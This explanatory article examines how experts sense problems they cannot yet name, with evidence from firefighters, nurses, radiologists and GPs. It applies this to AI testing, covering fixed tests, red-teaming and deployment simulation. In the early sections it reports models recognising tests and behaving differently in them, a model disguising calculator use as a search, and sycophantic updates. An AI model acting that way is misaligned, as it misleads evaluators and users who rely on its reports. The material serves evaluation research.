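# Expert intuition and the discovery of unknown failures in AI systems

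## What expert intuition and unknown failure modes are

Expert intuition is the ability of an experienced person to judge a situation quickly, often before they can explain the judgment. Psychologists have studied it in chess players, nurses, firefighters and doctors. Similarly, people who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes sense that a system is misbehaving, although they cannot yet name the fault and the formal tests look fine. Their impressions matter because companies rely heavily on tests when deciding whether to release a model, and test writers can cover only the faults they expect.

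Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Many now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. A model's behaviour comes largely from training on text and feedback, not from rules written by its makers, so they have to try a new version to learn how it behaves.

### How developers check a model before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran on new ChatGPT models at the time. Many used fixed test sets, which are lists of inputs with a rule for scoring the replies. Developers can run the same set on every version of a model and compare the results. OpenAI had such sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. It had others for safety, which dealt mostly with users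 who set out to do harm, and a bad result on those could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. OpenAI had both staff and outsiders red-team its most advanced models and risky new products, and asked them to look for new risks as well as known ones. Red-teamers can change their approach after a strange reply, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. But people who spend their time attacking a model may see little of how it responds to ordinary users' everyday problems.

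Hands-on testing is closer to ordinary use. Experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge how it behaves, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The testers know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that their work also involves "judgment and taste".

Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. These tests involve far more people than any team of testers could, but the results depend on what users favor, and users may well favor replies that are bad for them.

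Developers have since added to these checks. Besides the fixed tests, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers adversarial auditing, and monitoring during training and internal use. Internal use has also become a stage of checking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places it between research in a closed-off environment and public release.

### Why a fixed test misses what its author did not expect

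The author of a fixed test decides in advance which inputs to include and what to score, and either choice can cause the test to miss an unexpected fault. Suppose a team tests a tutoring model with 500 arithmetic problems and scores only the final number. If a new version starts to praise pupils for faulty working before it gives the right answer, the score stays the same. The score also stays the same if the new version gives bad advice only to pupils who say they are upset, because none of the 500 problems includes such a statement. Someone who reads the replies might notice the praise, but the score would not have helped them find it.

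The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a sense of what fixed tests cover for a current model. Besides evaluations by outside bodies, it includes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), deception in coding work, behaviour when a search tool is broken, and respect for warnings. Somebody had to think of each of these problems before anyone could measure it, and OpenAI accordingly files its fixed tests under the heading "Measuring known risks". Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

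OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) identifies three weaknesses of traditional tests. The first is coverage. The second is selection, because test writers tend to build tests around situations where trouble has already occurred. The third is that models can often tell when they are being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT‑5.2 to sort conversations into real ones and tests, the model labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and almost all of the traditional evaluations as tests.

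In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A test score can therefore mislead even about a fault that the test's author had in mind, and it can make a model look worse as well as better.

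One remedy is to start from real conversations. In OpenAI's deployment simulation method, researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write its own. They then search the new replies for faults, including kinds they have not seen before. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the researchers concluded that the method would have exposed "calculator hacking", in which a model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, before release. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour they identified in the ChatGPT conversations they analysed, and their conclusion relies partly on hindsight.

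OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Some such limit is unavoidable because a sample can easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing even one instance, and a person or a system still has to recognise that instance as a fault.

Other searches start from a sign of trouble, such as a user's worsening mood. OpenAI has used AI models to look through past conversations in which this happened, and found that these conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec. In July 2026 OpenAI also reported that limited internal use of a new long-running model had revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. Staff then wrote new evaluations from those incidents.

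### Failure modes and concerns

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong. Unlike a single bad output, such as one wrong date in a reply, it recurs under certain conditions, even if nobody has worked out what they are. For example, an AI system might tend to invent dates whenever a user asks about obscure battles. A developer can test for this tendency and try to correct it.

An unknown failure mode is one that nobody responsible for the system has yet described or written a test for. A problem can remain unknown to the developer even if thousands of users have run into it and complained to one another about it. In intermediate cases, a team is familiar with a type of failure in general but does not realise that the newest version of its system has it. Unless that team happens to have a test in place, it is in much the same practical position as one that has never heard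 of the problem.

A concern is a report that something seems wrong, made before the person can say exactly what or prove it. Some of OpenAI's testers raised one when they said that an April 2025 update to its GPT‑4o model "felt" slightly off. General practitioners use a related term, "sense of alarm", for their unease about a patient who shows no specific signs of illness. Unease counts as a concern here only if the person tells somebody, because colleagues cannot investigate unease they don't know about.

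### Recognition, rules of thumb and dislike

The most useful definition of intuition for this subject comes from Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who studied chess players. He wrote in 1992 that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, an expert's judgment responds to some feature of a situation, which he calls a cue. The cue gives the expert access to information in memory, which supplies the answer.

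Kahneman and Klein both endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Daniel Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment and Gary Klein had spent his studying experts whose intuitions served them well. They value Simon's account partly because it demystifies intuition. A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a person who notices that a friend looks tired. Both are responding to real cues, whether or not they can list them.

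Some quick judgments come not from recognition but from a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that supplies an answer where the person has no relevant skill. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people asked for the price of the ball immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at top American universities get this wrong, as do around 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

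Such errors often come from attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of the hard one. When people are told that a student could read fluently at age four, they guess that her university grades are about as impressive as her early reading, although the link between the two is weak. In AI testing, a tester asked to judge whether a long legal answer is accurate might actually be judging whether it reads smoothly.

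Recognition and substitution feel the same to the person experiencing them. Kahneman and Klein conclude that there is "no subjective marker" to tell a correct intuition from the product of a poor heuristic. Confidence does not reliably distinguish them either, because it often reflects how coherent a story is, and a story based on few facts can be very coherent. Heuristics are also frequently right, so a hunch that came from one is not necessarily false.

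Dislike differs from recognition and heuristic guesses because it involves no claim about the system that later evidence could support or undermine. A tester may find a new model's jokes tiresome or its paragraphs too long without believing that anything has gone wrong. In practice, dislike can be hard to distinguish from the other two, since a tester may dislike a model's tone because it is flattering but say only that it is annoying. A colleague can help by asking what the tester would expect to find if the unease were justified.

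### Measuring how good an alarm is

People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition is sound, so someone has to compare alarms with outcomes. Medical researchers do this with a small set of measures, which apply to any source of alarms, human or automatic.

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that raise an alarm, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that don't. The base rate is how common the problem is among all cases, whether or not they raise an alarm. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real problems, which is usually what a manager wants to know when a tester is worried.

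In an invented example, a tester with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 conversations, 10 of which contain a real problem.

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alarm | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The tester catches 8 of the 10 problems but also raises false alarms on 99 of the 990 harmless conversations, or 10%. The positive predictive value is therefore 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%. Many people find this surprisingly low given the tester's good scores. It is low because the base rate of problems is low. Harmless conversations are so much more common that even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

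The alarms are still useful. With them, a colleague has to read about 13 conversations on average to find each real problem, rather than 100, but misses two problems.

The likelihood ratio expresses what an alarm adds, separately from the base rate. It is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that a problem is present, and it equals the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

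odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a real problem before the alarm are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 99, which matches the top row of the table. The rule works because the alarm sounds for 80% of real problems and 10% of harmless cases, so the ratio of real problems to harmless cases is eight times higher among the cases that trigger it. Getting no alarm is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22, and it lowers the chance of a problem from 1% to roughly 0.2%.

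The same tester's alarms would be right more often if problems were more common. If 100 of the 1,000 conversations contained a problem, an alarm would raise the odds from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, and about 47% of alarms would be real. A second check can also raise the odds. In the original example, if a second tester with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, that would multiply the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 99, or about 39%. This assumes that the two testers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they have been discussing the model with each other.

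These measures are harder to obtain for AI than for medicine. Patients usually receive a diagnosis eventually, so researchers can count the illnesses that did not alarm the doctor. Nobody has a list of the AI failure modes that everyone missed, so researchers cannot calculate sensitivity. They can get around this by planting faults, although these may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

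### The path from a concern to a decision

A concern begins when a person responds to cues that something is wrong. In AI, that person may be a tester or researcher examining a model, or a user who meets the problem after release. The weight the concern deserves depends on how often such feelings have proved right in comparable work, and on whether the person has had a real chance to learn the relevant cues. Someone then has to turn the vague impression into a test that could show it to be mistaken. The organisation needs a way to collect concerns, including from people with no authority over the release, and its staff have to check them and decide whether to act. The order of these steps varies. A complaint may wait weeks before anyone tries to write a test for it, and a company may have to decide on a launch when the only evidence against it is the unease of a few experienced people.

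## How experts recognise that something is wrong

If intuition is recognition, it can easily explain how experts respond quickly to familiar problems. It is harder to explain how recognition could warn them about a problem they have never met, since nothing in memory would match it. Researchers who study experts at work think that experts know how a type of situation normally unfolds and become uneasy when events take a different course, even if they can't say why. The evidence comes from interviews with firefighters and nurses about real emergencies and from experiments on what radiologists see in medical images.

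### The recognition-primed decision model

In 1985 Gary Klein and two colleagues began studying how fire officers decide what to do when they may have less than a minute. They interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*). Each officer first described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it to establish the order of events and what the officer could see, hear and infer at each moment. The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points, which the researchers defined as moments when the officer could have done something else.

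Most of the time, the officers considered only one option. They compared options at fewer than 12% of the 156 decision points. At 127 of them, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what one usually does in that type of situation. The researchers had guessed that officers under time pressure would compare only two options, which seemed bold at the time because standard theories had people scoring many options against a list of criteria. The officers did not feel that they had been making decisions at all, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives, for instance by asking what a foolish novice might have done.

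Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. An officer first recognises a type of situation from the cues at the scene, the goals and the likely causes of what is happening. The officer then knows what to expect next and has a short queue of possible actions, starting with the most typical. The officer considers the first action, often by imagining how it would play out, and carries it out if it seems workable. If it has a flaw, the officer tries to fix it, and moves on to the next action only if that fails. The officer therefore chooses the first action that seems good enough, which may not be the best one available.

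One rescue shows the whole sequence, including its main weakness. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious and face down, on the metal supports of a sign while two firefighters held on to her. The officer in charge first thought of the standard rescue harness. It fastens from the front, and when he imagined turning her over to attach it, he realised that this would endanger her and his crew. He then considered a rescue strap, which had the same problem. He could not think of a simple way to adapt the strap, but he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckle easily from behind. He decided to use one within a minute of arriving.

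Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through the belt. She was saved only because another crew had raised a ladder below and caught her. The officer later realised that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists. He hadn't thought of this at the time because firefighters no longer saw ropes as a main rescue tool.

Recognition also needs relevant experience. One fire in the study, at an oil pumping station, took a week to contain and was unlike anything the local crews had seen, so even officers with decades of experience were in effect novices. The crews argued over what to do for two days and spent a third day just planning. They eventually brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and could immediately see what was needed.

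The study relies on what officers could remember and put into words. The researchers had no formal check on whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way, and they offered their model as a hypothesis for others to test. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers have since replicated the model in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

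### When an expectation fails

Expectations are the part of the model that matters most for detecting faults, because events can contradict them. At a fire in a plastics factory, an officer aimed his hoses at what seemed to be the source of the smoke. If he was right, the smoke should start to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. When his crew reported that part of the roof felt spongy, he checked it himself, because any roof can feel spongy to people who haven't walked on many. This one really was spongy, so he ordered everyone off it.

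In a more dramatic example, a fire captain led his crew into a smoke-filled house. They sprayed the flames they could see in a back room, but the water had little effect. The room was unusually hot and quiet. The captain had no idea what was going on, but he ordered his crew to leave. Almost immediately the floor gave way. The main fire had been in the basement below them.

The captain attributed his decision to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues suggest that he had noticed a mismatch between this fire and the house fires he knew. The heat, the noise and the effect of water did not fit together in the usual way. He therefore knew that he had misjudged the situation before he knew what was happening. An AI tester who feels that a model is "off" but can't name the fault is in a similar position. However, basement fires were a well-known danger, and the captain didn't realise that he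 was standing above one, whereas an unknown failure mode may be new to everybody.

This story has become a standard illustration of expert intuition, but it is weak evidence on its own. The captain told it ten years after the event, and the researchers, not the captain, supplied the explanation. They found only three mismatches of this kind among the 156 decision points. The study also wasn't designed to count false alarms, so it doesn't show how often officers felt uneasy in buildings that turned out to be safe.

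### Doubting one's frame

Klein later looked more directly at the moment when people first become concerned. For *Problem detection* (2004), Klein, Pliske and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 incident accounts, most from earlier interviews with people such as nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers and firefighters. They also interviewed five wildland firefighters and three surgeons.

In the central case, an experienced nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit was supervising a new nurse who had nearly finished her orientation. As the experienced nurse walked past one of the babies, he caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. His chart showed an unstable temperature, and his heel was still bleeding from a blood test several minutes earlier. When she asked how he was doing, the new nurse said he seemed kind of sleepy. The experienced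 nurse immediately fetched a doctor, who put the baby on antibiotics. He was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The new nurse had noticed one of the most important signs. The baby's temperature had dropped over four readings in a row, and each time she had turned up the heat in the incubator. She thought he was getting cold, but her supervisor saw the readings as part of a pattern and concluded that he was getting sick.

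An older theory would explain the difference by how many signs each nurse had registered. In 1986 the management researcher David Cowan proposed that people accumulate discrepancies between what they observe and what they want. Once these pass a threshold, people notice them and decide whether they amount to a problem. On this view, the experienced nurse added up the signs from the skin, belly, temperature and bleeding until the total was high enough to alarm her.

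Klein, Pliske and colleagues object that she was concerned from the first glance, and found several of the other signs only because she went looking for them. They think the hard part is recognising that something is a discrepancy. A falling temperature does not add to the doubts of someone who already has a satisfactory explanation for it. They also argue that the relevant comparison is with what a person expects, more than with what the person wants. This distinction is useful in AI testing, because a warm, admiring reply may please everyone who reads it but still surprise a tester who expected the model to point out an obvious mistake.

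They explain the case with their data/frame model. A frame is a person's current account of a situation, such as "this baby is cold", and detecting a problem starts with doubting it. People build a frame from the information they have, but the frame then affects what else they look for and how they interpret it. They may add detail to the frame, defend it by explaining away whatever does not fit, compare it with another or replace it.

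Sometimes a single fact is enough to cause this doubt. In one naval exercise, a commander who expected a raid by about 40 aircraft thought six approaching planes were the first wave. More than 30 others then appeared from a different direction, and he realised that the six had been a diversion. This took no special expertise to see, but by then it was too late to intercept the main raid at a safe distance.

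Subtle cues are harder to explain. The researchers admit that their account of them seems circular, because a person has to see the cue in order to doubt the frame, but may need to doubt the frame in order to see the cue. They answer that seeing the cue and doubting the frame may be the same mental act. The experienced nurse already knew what a baby with sepsis looks like, so she saw the mottled skin as a sign of trouble without first having to work out what it might mean. The new nurse could presumably see the mottling too, but didn't have that alternative frame.

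This answer is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because anyone who notices a problem can be said to have changed their frame. The evidence against Cowan is also weaker than it may seem. The researchers report that none of their cases fitted his theory, but they deliberately focused on cases with subtle cues and did not count how often each kind of detection occurred. Slow accumulation may well be common in the cases they set aside.

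They do make one testable prediction. If people explain away a series of small oddities, they should become more committed to their frame, so that even conclusive evidence has less effect than it would have had at the start. Doubt would then grow little or not at all for a long time before the frame suddenly collapsed, whereas Cowan's theory implies that doubt builds up more steadily.

### Missing events and oddities explained away

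Some of the most informative cues are expected events that don't happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, but noticed that none of the other ships in the area was sending messages about a missile. If the report had been true, they should all have detected the missile and warned one another. He correctly concluded that the report was probably false.

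People notice such cues only if they have the relevant expectation. A reader can spot an odd word in a chatbot's reply without knowing much about chatbots, but has to know how the chatbot normally responds to notice that it failed to ask an obvious question or object to a dangerous plan.

Conversely, an event that looks normal can be a warning in context. One nurse cared for a baby born at 25 or 26 weeks who had fine tremors on one side and thrust his tongue slightly, as if he were sucking. Most babies suck, but those born this early do not usually have the reflex. The nurse believed that he was having seizures, and it took her until the third night to convince a doctor. Tests then showed a severe bleed. She needed a sense of what was normal for a baby of that age, because a general idea of a healthy newborn would have misled her.

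Expertise can also make it harder to recognise that something is wrong. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied operators in settings such as nuclear power plants and steel mills who kept to an explanation after evidence contradicted it. The explanation had usually been correct, or at least reasonable, when they first adopted it. Klein, Pliske and colleagues suggest that experts may be more prone than novices to this fixation because they know more ways to explain away contradictory evidence. People who joined the team later often found the problem, since they had not spent hours defending the old explanation.

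An experienced AI tester could easily do the same. After a strange reply, the tester might recall that models vary between attempts, that the prompt was ambiguous, or that the previous version once did something similar. These explanations are dangerous because each would often be right. A colleague who knows less about the model might just say that the reply is strange.

Experts are sometimes right, however, to explain evidence away. Another nurse in the review was looking after a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky. A quick test put the baby's blood sugar between 45 and 90, and anything below 45 would have been critical. The nurse didn't believe the result. She repeated the test several times, wondering whether the strips were faulty or she was using them wrongly, and finally asked for a laboratory test, which showed that the true figure was 25. She was right to trust her impression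 of the baby over an objective measurement. Unlike the fixated operators, she went on to get a better measurement, which could have shown that she was wrong.

How experts respond to an anomaly also depends on the purpose of their work. In *How Do Scientists Respond to Anomalies?* (2009), Trickett, Trafton and Schunn recorded three physical scientists and five navy weather forecasters thinking aloud as they worked. The scientists tended to imagine how the data would look if conditions were different. For example, an astronomer who saw an odd intrusion in a map of velocities in a galaxy pictured the map without streaming motions to see whether the intrusion would disappear. The forecasters tended instead to adjust the weather map in their heads. In a second study, novice forecasters mainly compared one image with another.

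These groups are very small, but the researchers' explanation is sensible. An anomaly may lead a scientist to a discovery, whereas a forecaster has to resolve it and issue a forecast. Testers with a release date approaching are probably more like the forecaster, and may settle for the first explanation that lets them carry on.

A person's general attitude, or stance, also matters. In half of the neonatal incidents that Klein, Pliske and colleagues reviewed, the nurse was already on the alert for trouble. Skilled weather forecasters start work by looking for "the problem of the day", while less skilled ones often just try to make the best estimate. But people who are too suspicious become nervous and overreact to minor, passing signs.

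### What radiologists detect in half a second

Experiments, unlike interviews, can show whether an expert detected something at first glance or only remembers it that way, because researchers control what the expert sees and already know the right answer. Radiologists often say that a mammogram (a breast X-ray) looks bad before they have found anything specific. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. They showed experienced radiologists each image for half a second, then covered it with a white outline of the breasts. The radiologists rated how normal the image was on a scale from 0 to 100 and tried to mark the location of any abnormality.

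The researchers measured accuracy with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well ratings separate abnormal images from normal ones. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing. The radiologists averaged 1.14 when they saw both breasts of the same woman. Someone with that score and no bias towards either answer would correctly classify about 72% of the abnormal images and the same share of the normal ones. But the radiologists located the abnormality no better than chance, even when they were confident that there was one.

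Three further experiments help to rule out simple explanations. The radiologists could still do the task when they saw only one breast, so they were not just noticing a difference between left and right. They did better than chance even when the image showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, although d′ fell to 0.59. They could also weakly distinguish small patches of tissue without a tumour from patches of normal breasts. Breast density did not seem to explain the results either, since density ratings barely correlated with abnormality ratings. Most of the useful information was in the fine detail, as d′ was 0.97 when only that was visible and 0.26 when only the coarse structure remained.

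In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues asked 23 radiologists to glance at older mammograms that had been reported as normal, from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. The radiologists could pick up a signal even in some images without visible signs of the disease. The researchers conclude that the radiologists had learned to detect some property of the texture spread across the breast tissue. In an earlier study by Evans and others, people without medical training performed at chance on the same kind of task, so the skill appears to come with experience.

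These experiments are probably the best evidence that an expert can correctly sense a problem without being able to identify or locate it. A manager should not dismiss a tester's concern merely because the tester can't point to a faulty sentence. But the signal is weak. Evans and colleagues put the base rate of cancer in screening at about 0.3%. At a d′ of 1.14, an alarm from an unbiased reader has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which would raise the chance of cancer from 3 in 1,000 to between 7 and 8 in 1,000. That might justify a closer look at the image, but not a diagnosis.

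First impressions are also unstable. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* describes a study in which 39 radiologists twice rated the same mammograms, each shown for half a second. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.75 is good, no radiologist's two sets of ratings reached 0.75, and only 13 radiologists reached 0.6. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. Much of a single impression is therefore noise, so it is worth getting a second one from the same person or a colleague.

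More viewing time does not necessarily help radiologists pick up the signal. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) found no consistent difference in performance between half-second and unlimited views. Reading a conversation is a different task from glancing at an image, so these results don't imply that AI testers can judge a model in half a second. Radiologists also see many images of the same kind and can often learn later which patients had cancer. AI testers may not have comparable opportunities to learn.

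### What experts overlook

The skill that helps radiologists find tumours can also make them miss other things. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

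This is called inattentional blindness, and the radiologists' training did not prevent it. They were much better than untrained observers at finding nodules, and a few saw the gorilla, while none of the untrained observers did. But most had tuned their attention to small white spots, and a large dark shape was irrelevant to that search. The gorilla is an artificial example, since no radiologist has reason to expect one, but the 2024 review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* also covers studies in which the unexpected object mattered to the patient, such as a large breast mass.

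The review also mentions that radiologists who find one abnormality become less likely to notice others. Klein, Pliske and colleagues describe a similar problem in people who manage complex equipment. When there are two faults, they may blame the first for all the symptoms and never look for the second. An AI tester who has just established that a new model is too wordy might likewise attribute a vague, evasive answer to wordiness.

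Experts can also miss things they are looking for if those things are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, in a task that resembled baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reports from Wolfe's laboratory work that a typical searcher would miss about four of 20 weapons in a stack of 40 bags, but eight or nine of the same 20 in a stack of 1,000.

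In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (2026), Cox describes the usual explanation of the low-prevalence effect. When people seldom find a target, they demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up sooner on images that seem empty. As a result, they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms.

Some of these errors may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argue in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people get used to answering "no" and respond too quickly. Participants who could correct their previous answer caught many of their own mistakes. An "undo" button would solve much of the problem if this were the whole explanation.

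*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the single session. Radiologists in a clinic don't respond with rapid key presses, so hasty responses are unlikely to account for the whole gap. The two settings also differed in other ways, though. For example, radiologists in the single session knew they were in a study.

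The rarity of each kind of target matters, too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the instances of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the instances of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a person who is good at finding problems in general can still miss most instances of one unusual problem.

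These findings suggest that a tester who catches 80% of faults in a practice set full of them may catch considerably fewer in ordinary conversations, where faults are rare. The tester's false-alarm rate would probably fall as well. An organisation that plants faults to measure its testers' performance should therefore keep those faults rare. Otherwise, the results are likely to overstate the share of faults the testers catch in ordinary conversations.

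### Recognising software failures without a written answer

The closest parallel to AI testing in the older literature is the testing of conventional software. In *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2013) video-recorded 12 testing sessions at four companies while the testers thought aloud. Exploratory testers decide what to try next as they go, without a detailed script that states the correct result of each step. The researchers wanted to know how testers recognised wrong results without such a script.

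Researchers found that software testers relied on their own knowledge, which the researchers sorted into three kinds. The first was knowledge of the field in which people would use the software. For instance, a tester who knows payroll might see that a deduction is far too small for the salary. The second was knowledge of the particular system, including how its parts work together. The third was general knowledge of software, which can be enough to tell that a screen should not go blank after a click. Testers used their knowledge both to judge results and to choose what to test.

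Many of the failures were outside the area the tester was supposed to be examining. The researchers call these "windfall failures". This seems to conflict with the gorilla study, in which radiologists overlooked something large because they were searching for something else. The difference may be that the radiologists had a specific target and many images to get through, whereas exploratory testers were free to follow up anything that looked odd. If so, testers told to "check whether the model gives accurate medical advice" would be less likely to notice an unrelated fault than testers invited to use the model and see how it behaves. The recordings can't settle this because the researchers did not compare the two kinds of instruction.

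Klein, Pliske and colleagues hypothesise that people who receive a computer's appraisal of a situation are slower to detect early signs of trouble than people who build up their own picture of it. If they are right, testers who read automated summaries of a model's conversations may be slower to notice problems than testers who read the conversations themselves.

A sense of what is normal is harder to acquire for an AI model than for a payroll program. A payroll program should calculate the same deduction every time, so one wrong figure reveals a fault. A language model may answer the same question differently on each attempt, so a tester has to see many answers before knowing which differences are unusual. A new version can then make much of that knowledge out of date. People who know the previous version well should be the first to notice a change in behaviour, but they may have trouble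 telling a harmful change from a harmless one. They are also poorly placed to notice a fault that both versions share. If every model they have used flatters people a little, they will expect the new one to do the same.

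## How accurate doctors' gut feelings are

The mammogram experiments show that trained experts can detect a real signal in half a second, but not how often an uneasy expert is right in ordinary work. The best evidence on that comes from general practitioners (GPs), who see many patients with minor complaints and a few whose serious illness looks minor at first. Medical records later show which patients were seriously ill.

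Estimates of how accurate doctors' gut feelings are vary widely. In one study, the odds of serious illness were about 25 times as high when the doctor felt alarmed. In several others they were two or three times as high, and in a large study of children with coughs, the doctor's alarm added nothing to the examination findings. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a gut feeling and what they compared it with.

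### Turning a feeling into a questionnaire

Researchers first had to establish what doctors mean by a gut feeling. For *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* (2009), Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues brought together 28 Dutch GPs in four discussion groups. The moderator asked about the "non-analytical" side of diagnosis without mentioning gut feelings, but every group soon brought them up.

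The GPs described two kinds of gut feeling, a sense of alarm and a sense of reassurance. Some felt alarm physically, in the stomach or as a faster heartbeat. When they felt reassured, they were sure about what to do and how the illness would develop, even without a diagnosis. They noticed alarm when it happened, but often recognised reassurance only afterwards.

Many of the doctors explained both feelings by saying that things did or did not "fit". They compared the patient with what they expected, based on either the disease or what they knew of that person. This closely resembles the failed expectations that Klein and colleagues found in firefighters.

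One GP in the groups had suspected that something was wrong with a man who had tightness in his chest but seemed well. The man turned out to be having a heart attack, although he had no clear signs of one. The GP said it would now not matter if the next four patients referred to hospital had nothing wrong with them. That may be sensible, since a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary referral. But it also shows how one memorable success can sustain a doctor's trust in gut feelings through a run of false alarms, so that trust is weak evidence that the feelings are accurate.

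Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues (2009) then sought an agreed definition in *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice*. They used a Delphi procedure, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see how the group responded and then rate revised versions. The 27 Dutch and Belgian experts scored each statement from 1 to 9, and a statement passed if at least 70% of them gave it 7 or more. Seven of eleven statements had passed after four rounds. These statements define a sense of alarm as the uneasy feeling of a GP who is "concerned about a possible adverse outcome, even though specific indications are lacking".

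The experts also agreed that the alarm fades as the diagnosis and the right treatment become clearer. By this definition, a GP who has just found a lump in a patient's breast may be very worried without having a sense of alarm, because the worry has a specific cause. Several later accuracy studies did not distinguish this kind of worry from a sense of alarm.

*Family physicians' diagnostic gut feelings are measurable* (Stolper, Van de Wiel and colleagues, 2013) turned the agreed statements into the Gut Feelings Questionnaire. The doctor rates one statement about reassurance and five about alarm on a five-point scale. In the final question, the doctor indicates whether something is wrong with the picture, everything fits, or it is impossible to say.

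There is no independent way to find out whether a doctor has a gut feeling, so the researchers tested the questionnaire on 16 written cases. They based nearly all of these on patients they had seen themselves, and labelled each with the feeling that had played a role at the time. After a trial with 26 GPs, they classed 11 of the cases as clear and five as ambiguous. Another 49 experienced GPs then judged ten cases each. Their final answers correlated strongly with the labels in the clear cases (0.72, where 1 is a perfect match) and hardly at all in the ambiguous ones (0.16), as the researchers had predicted. The questionnaire's items also measured much the same thing (internal consistency was 0.91 out of 1).

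Doctors often disagreed about the same facts. One ambiguous case was labelled "alarm", but only four of 30 GPs felt alarmed and 18 felt reassured. But nearly all the doctors (97%) felt reassured about a young woman with itching and discharge after a course of antibiotics.

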